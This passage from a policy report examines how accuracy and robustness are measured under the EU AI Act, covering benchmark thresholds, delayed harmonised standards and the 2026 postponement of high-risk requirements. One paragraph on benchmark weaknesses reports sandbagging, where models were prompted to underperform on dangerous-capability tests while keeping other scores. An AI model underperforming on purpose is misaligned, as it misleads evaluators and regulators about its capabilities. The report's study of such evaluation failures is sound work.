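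Systems that generate text are harder to measure because the same question can produce different answers on different runs. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) propose that laboratories reproduce the measured performance rather than the identical output. A laboratory would first fix the software versions and random settings to obtain a baseline, then vary the conditions in ways that resemble real use and report how much the results changed.

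### Setting an acceptance threshold

A program can first be compared with people doing the same job, but this alone does not set a threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be with the average dermatologist or the best one. They suggest that a program replacing dermatologists' check-ups should do better than the dermatologists, but that a lower standard may be enough for one that supports a general practitioner. For an entirely new procedure, there may be no human performance to compare it with.

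Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, offer a formula for robustness thresholds:

threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop)

The floor comes from the state of the art, for example a published benchmark or a future harmonised standard. The provider states the claimed level in its technical documentation. With an invented floor of 0.80, a claimed level of 0.92 and a tolerated drop of 0.05, the threshold is 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87. If the provider had claimed 0.82, the subtraction would give 0.77, which is below the floor, so the threshold would be 0.80.

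The formula bases each provider's threshold on its own claims and requires the provider to record where its numbers came from, so that an assessor can challenge them. Paul and Nandy built the formula into an automated compliance check and tested it on two commercial systems, where it found the same problems as a manual audit. That result supports the automation more than the thresholds, which they acknowledge still rest on expert judgement. The formula also rewards modest claims, because a provider that promises less faces a lower threshold, down to the floor, and much therefore depends on who sets that floor.

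Sampling uncertainty also complicates the decision. Suppose the threshold of 0.87 applies to sensitivity on poor photographs, and the program finds 180 of 200 melanomas. The observed sensitivity of 0.90 passes, but its confidence interval starts at about 0.85, so the true sensitivity could be too low. The program would need to find about 450 of 500 for the whole interval to be above the threshold. If a rule doesn't specify whether the observed sensitivity or the lower end of the interval must pass, providers can choose the easier test.

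### Common methods without common thresholds

The strongest argument against relying on benchmarks is that no test can determine which errors a society should accept. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) urges regulators to instead require repeated evaluation of systems where they are used and for their actual purpose, with forums where the people affected can contest the decisions. The net-benefit calculation supports the basic objection, because whether Program B counted as useful or harmful depended on the value placed on finding a melanoma, while its test results stayed the same.

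Bisconti and Galisai accept that general standards cannot set meaningful thresholds for every sector. But they argue that without shared methods, each provider would invent its own form of proof, leaving assessors with evidence of "limited comparability across cases". They propose that general standards define the families of tests and require confidence intervals for safety-relevant metrics, while additional documents for each sector set the thresholds. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) also states that the choice and weighting of metrics depend on context, but proposes that providers declare and justify them in a standard format.

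This reply is convincing for comparisons between products, because two hospitals that disagree about how many false alarms to tolerate could still both benefit from knowing how two products performed on the same patients. Setting the sector thresholds would be harder. Bisconti and Galisai imagine a medical document that specifies minimum sensitivity and specificity for stated ranges of disease frequency. Van Calster and colleagues object to using minimum sensitivity on its own, because a sensitivity of 90 per cent can imply very different trade-offs depending on specificity and how common the disease is. Stating all three, as Bisconti and Galisai propose, meets much of that objection, but the people writing the document would still have to agree on how much weight to give a false alarm.

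### Weaknesses of existing benchmarks

Comparable results are of little use if the shared test is bad. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reviews criticisms of benchmarks. The researchers started from one well-known critique, followed its references and the later works that cited it, and repeated the process. They found about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the criticisms into nine groups. Because they selected works mainly about the faults of benchmarks, the review is a good catalogue of what can go wrong but cannot show how often it does.

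One group of criticisms concerns validity, meaning whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim. In a case from 2019, a model that appeared to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by over 20 per cent when researchers removed the images with drains. The model was therefore weakest on untreated patients, for whom a hospital would have wanted to use it.

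Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. In 2023, researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on programming problems from a competition website. It regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy ones added later, which suggests that it had memorised answers to the earlier problems. Developers seldom provide the information needed to rule this out. A 2024 study found that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 models. The risk also applies to other AI systems. A melanoma detector, for example, could have been trained on the same public images that are later used to test it.

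Developers can deliberately game a benchmark by tuning a model to the format of the test or publishing only its best results. They can also make a model look weaker than it is to avoid regulation, a practice called sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their scores on harmless ones. Outsiders often cannot check published results. Of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in another study, only four came with the scripts needed to replicate the results.

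*Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few evaluated capabilities rigorously. Its sample is better evidence of how common the weaknesses are, but it covers language models, not the specialised systems that make up much of the high-risk category. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that such scores are an unreliable basis for compliance rules. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, this danger will stay mostly hypothetical unless a harmonised standard adopts a weak benchmark.

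Eriksson and colleagues call for standard methods of judging which benchmarks deserve trust, not for regulators to standardise the benchmarks themselves. They state that their views are not the Commission's official position. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre summarises the review in *AI benchmarking* (2025), which lists conditions for benchmarks to meet, including clear documentation, defined tasks and metrics, tests of real-world capabilities, attention to errors as well as successes, and regular updates to prevent gaming and contamination. Meeting these conditions takes continuing work. For a melanoma benchmark, someone would have to keep the test images away from developers, replace any that leaked, and repeat the tests when providers changed their products.

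## What has been done since the Act was adopted

### Action under Article 15(2)

Under Article 15(2), the Commission's role is to encourage others to build and maintain benchmarks. In April 2026, almost two years after the Act was adopted, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain whether anyone was developing benchmarks under this clause, what form they would take, or how they would handle value judgements that differ from field to field. They also knew of no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that clarified what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is.

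The Commission has supported some related work. The 2025 review by its Joint Research Centre helps people judge the quality of a benchmark, but it did not produce one for high-risk systems. Since 2023, the EU and its Member States have co-funded testing and experimentation facilities for AI in health care, manufacturing, agriculture and cities, where companies can try out products in realistic conditions. These facilities predate the Act, so they cannot have been set up because of Article 15(2). A trial at one of them does not necessarily produce a method that other companies can reuse.

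The European Commission's best evidence that it has acted on Article 15(2) is probably its request for harmonised standards. It first made the request in May 2023, before Parliament had voted on Article 58a, and replaced it in June 2025, when the Act was already in force. The Commission could argue that asking for metrics and tools encourages "measurement methodologies". It would probably defeat a lawsuit for failure to act with that argument, but the argument is less convincing for benchmarks, because standards committees write documents and do not normally maintain test data or run tests.

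### The standard on accuracy and robustness

CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. A September 2025 timeline from the Council of the European Union gives the next deadline as August 2026, while European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated on 21 October 2026, gives it as August 2025. They missed that deadline too, whichever date is correct. By October 2026 they had published only one of the requested standards, on quality management, which covers how a provider organises its work and not how well its system performs.

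Accuracy and robustness were originally part of a broader "AI trustworthiness framework". StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, lists five of the areas requested by the Commission that the framework was meant to cover: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. By late 2025 JTC 21 had split the framework into two drafts, and the second, prEN 18229-2, covered accuracy and robustness ("prEN" marks a draft European standard).

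According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, this draft was meant to set out how providers should select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what they should document. The maker of a melanoma detector would then have a common procedure for justifying its choice of sensitivity or specificity. The draft would probably not set a minimum value for either, partly because, as the researchers note, experts do not agree on acceptable error rates across fields. The draft's listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS), *AI trustworthiness framework*, also suggests that the document is general. It describes "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular sectors and applications.

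The draft then fell behind schedule. Its first comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gave 11 February 2026 as the expected start of the public enquiry, when anyone in a member country can comment. That enquiry probably did not take place as planned. By July 2026, a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed prEN 18229-2 as a transparency standard and did not include accuracy or robustness among the main projects.

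Accuracy and robustness now have separate projects. DIN, the German standards institute, lists accuracy as Part 4 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-4) and robustness as Part 5 (prEN 18229-5), both with a starting date of 4 August 2026. Neither entry gives a stage or an expected publication date. The drafters have presumably kept text from the earlier version, so the new date does not necessarily mean that they started over.

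The old number can mislead anyone looking for the accuracy standard. DIN still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but the abstract describes a document about transparency. According to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy that are "not specific to any particular sector". A standard with that scope is unlikely to contain a figure that a provider could use as a pass mark.

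The framework's five parts now match the five areas in the call for experts. JTC 21 may have split the framework to match those areas, or to finish the easier subjects without waiting for the work on accuracy. Either way, the split allows logging and transparency to go ahead separately.

### Why the standard is late

ETUC reported that Commission officials at JTC 21's meeting in November 2025 blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, so presumably too few people had both the right knowledge and enough time to draft.

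In October 2025 the standards bodies agreed that they could skip the formal vote on a priority draft and publish it as a standard if the public enquiry had a positive outcome. CEN and CENELEC (2025) explained that the committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, and called the change exceptional and temporary. If commenters found that the standard allowed a misleading accuracy metric, providers could still be using the first version while the committee prepared a corrected one.

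ETUC reported that the Commission had added a check before the public enquiry to assess whether each requested standard was suitable for legal recognition. This can spare a committee from finishing a standard only for the Commission to refuse it, but it can also cause delay earlier on. The Commission's review of a working draft of the cybersecurity standard, for example, led the drafting team to rewrite it extensively.

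The quality management standard gives a rough idea of how long the remaining stages take. It was published in October 2026, about nine months after its public enquiry closed on 22 January. That period included a formal vote, according to CEN and CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, so a standard that skipped the vote could be published sooner. At the same pace, the enquiry on an accuracy standard would have to close by early March 2027 for the standard to be published by 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk requirements apply. If the enquiry lasted twelve weeks, as JTC 21's enquiry on AI management systems did, it would have to open by early December 2026. Even on that schedule, providers would have no time to adapt, and the standard would not create a presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

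On 28 October 2026, after a JTC 21 meeting in Winterthur, Switzerland, CEN and CENELEC published a news item with a more optimistic headline, saying the AI Act standards were in the "final stretch" before publication. This is plausible for risk management, whose public enquiry ran until the end of July 2026, but the accuracy and robustness projects were less than three months old in their new form.

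Outsiders struggle to check progress because, as ETUC notes, confidentiality rules cover all standards projects under way. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness in how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission requests the standards but does not write them.

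### Methods for images and text

JTC 21 and its international counterpart are also writing documents for particular kinds of task, which come closer to the measurement methodologies in Article 15(2). The draft prEN 18281 covers computer vision systems, which analyse or generate images and video, so it would be relevant to a melanoma detector. According to ETUC, it defines methods for evaluating the quality of such a system's results and gives guidance on selecting, applying and interpreting these methods. ISO/IEC 23282 does the same for systems that process language, and covers both numerical metrics and other forms of evaluation.

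Each has a companion document that clarifies the names of tasks. This is useful because experts use competing terms for the same task. A program that decides whether a photograph shows a melanoma needs different metrics from one that outlines the melanoma's edges. Unless developers name these tasks consistently, two of them could report figures for "melanoma detection" that are not comparable.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the vision and language documents as technical reports, which normally only provide information, but ETUC and the Luxembourg authorities list them as future standards, which can contain requirements. ISO/IEC 23282 is an international standard, so it would also need a European version to have legal effect under the Act.

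JTC 21's draft standard on data sets, prEN 18284, is to define metrics for qualities such as representativeness. These could help an assessor who suspects that a melanoma detector's test images include too few patients with dark skin. Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, the third part of an international series on the robustness of neural networks, explains how to select and apply statistical methods for testing their robustness. By December 2025 it had reached a ballot as a draft international standard.

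| Subject | Document | Latest reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published, October 2026 | European Parliament Research |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry until end of July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project since 4 August 2026 | DIN |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project since 4 August 2026 | DIN |
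| Evaluation of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Evaluation of language systems | ISO/IEC 23282 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Quality of data sets | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

### The postponement of the high-risk requirements

The EU has delayed the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, partly because the standards were late. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved that date to December 2027 for Annex III uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The legislators' other main reason was that the national authorities and assessment arrangements were also late. They concluded that keeping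 the original date would have raised the cost of compliance without justification.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the requirements to the availability of standards and other support. The adopted text sets fixed dates instead. If the accuracy standard is not ready by December 2027, providers of Annex III systems will have to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy without it. The Regulation's preamble urges the Commission to have support measures in place "in due time", but this does not entitle providers to a further delay.

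The Regulation left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but added to the AI Act a rule already in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Under this rule, systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements also count as meeting those of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. There is no equivalent rule for accuracy and robustness.

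Some systems may never have to meet the accuracy requirement. Under the Act's transitional rule, as the preamble to the Regulation explains it, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. A provider that first sold a melanoma detector in July 2028 could therefore still sell it to private clinics in 2030 without having met Article 15, although medical-device law would still apply. The rule spares manufacturers from reassessing old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major improvements afterwards.

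Several other changes could eventually affect how providers measure accuracy:

- The preamble calls on the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI requirements with those of particular product laws. These could be the place for the sector-specific thresholds that Bisconti and Galisai propose. But the drafters are supposed to base them on the general AI standards already cited in the Official Journal, so a delay to the accuracy standard could hold them up too.
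- Providers of AI in regulated products can now test their systems in real-world conditions before sale, subject to safeguards and to the product laws. For medical software, this could reveal failures that a fixed set of images would miss.
- Independent bodies already approved under product law can, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They may have to judge accuracy before a standard exists.

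Regulatory sandboxes, whose rules must support tools for testing and benchmarking, are also still partly at the planning stage. According to European Parliament Research, each Member State should have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027.

### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose AI models have moved faster. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Standards for these models are even further behind, however: as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked CEN and CENELEC to write any, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, published in July 2025. It presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, although following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

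The code nevertheless contains more specific commitments on evaluation than anything yet in force for high-risk systems. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to evaluate their most powerful models for systemic risks and, in many cases, to bring in independent outside evaluators. In 2025 the AI Office also invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total for technical help with its work on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. One of the contracts was for software to run evaluations.

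This work is of limited use for Article 15. An evaluator who tests whether a language model could help someone build a weapon wants to know the worst it can do, whereas the maker of a melanoma detector has to show how reliably its product performs one task on a particular group of patients. Some techniques, such as reporting uncertainty and keeping test questions secret, work for both, but each needs its own test data and acceptable error rates.

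The difference in speed has several likely causes. The AI Office supervises a small number of model developers and can commission evaluations directly. For high-risk systems, a committee with members from many countries has to agree on methods for products as different as exam-scoring software and medical devices, and national authorities will do most of the enforcement. The EU could also start with a voluntary code for general-purpose models, whereas a harmonised standard has legal effects that justify a slower procedure.

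The two areas overlap when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, for example when a developer of language models sells a tool that sorts job applications. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility for supervising such systems, with some exceptions, including when the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. From December 2027 the Office may therefore have to decide whether such a tool's accuracy is "appropriate". The Regulation also makes the Commission responsible for any outside assessment that a system under the Office's supervision needs before sale. The preamble calls for the Office to have enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. The Commission may need a way to measure the accuracy of some high-risk systems even if no one else has developed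 one with its encouragement.
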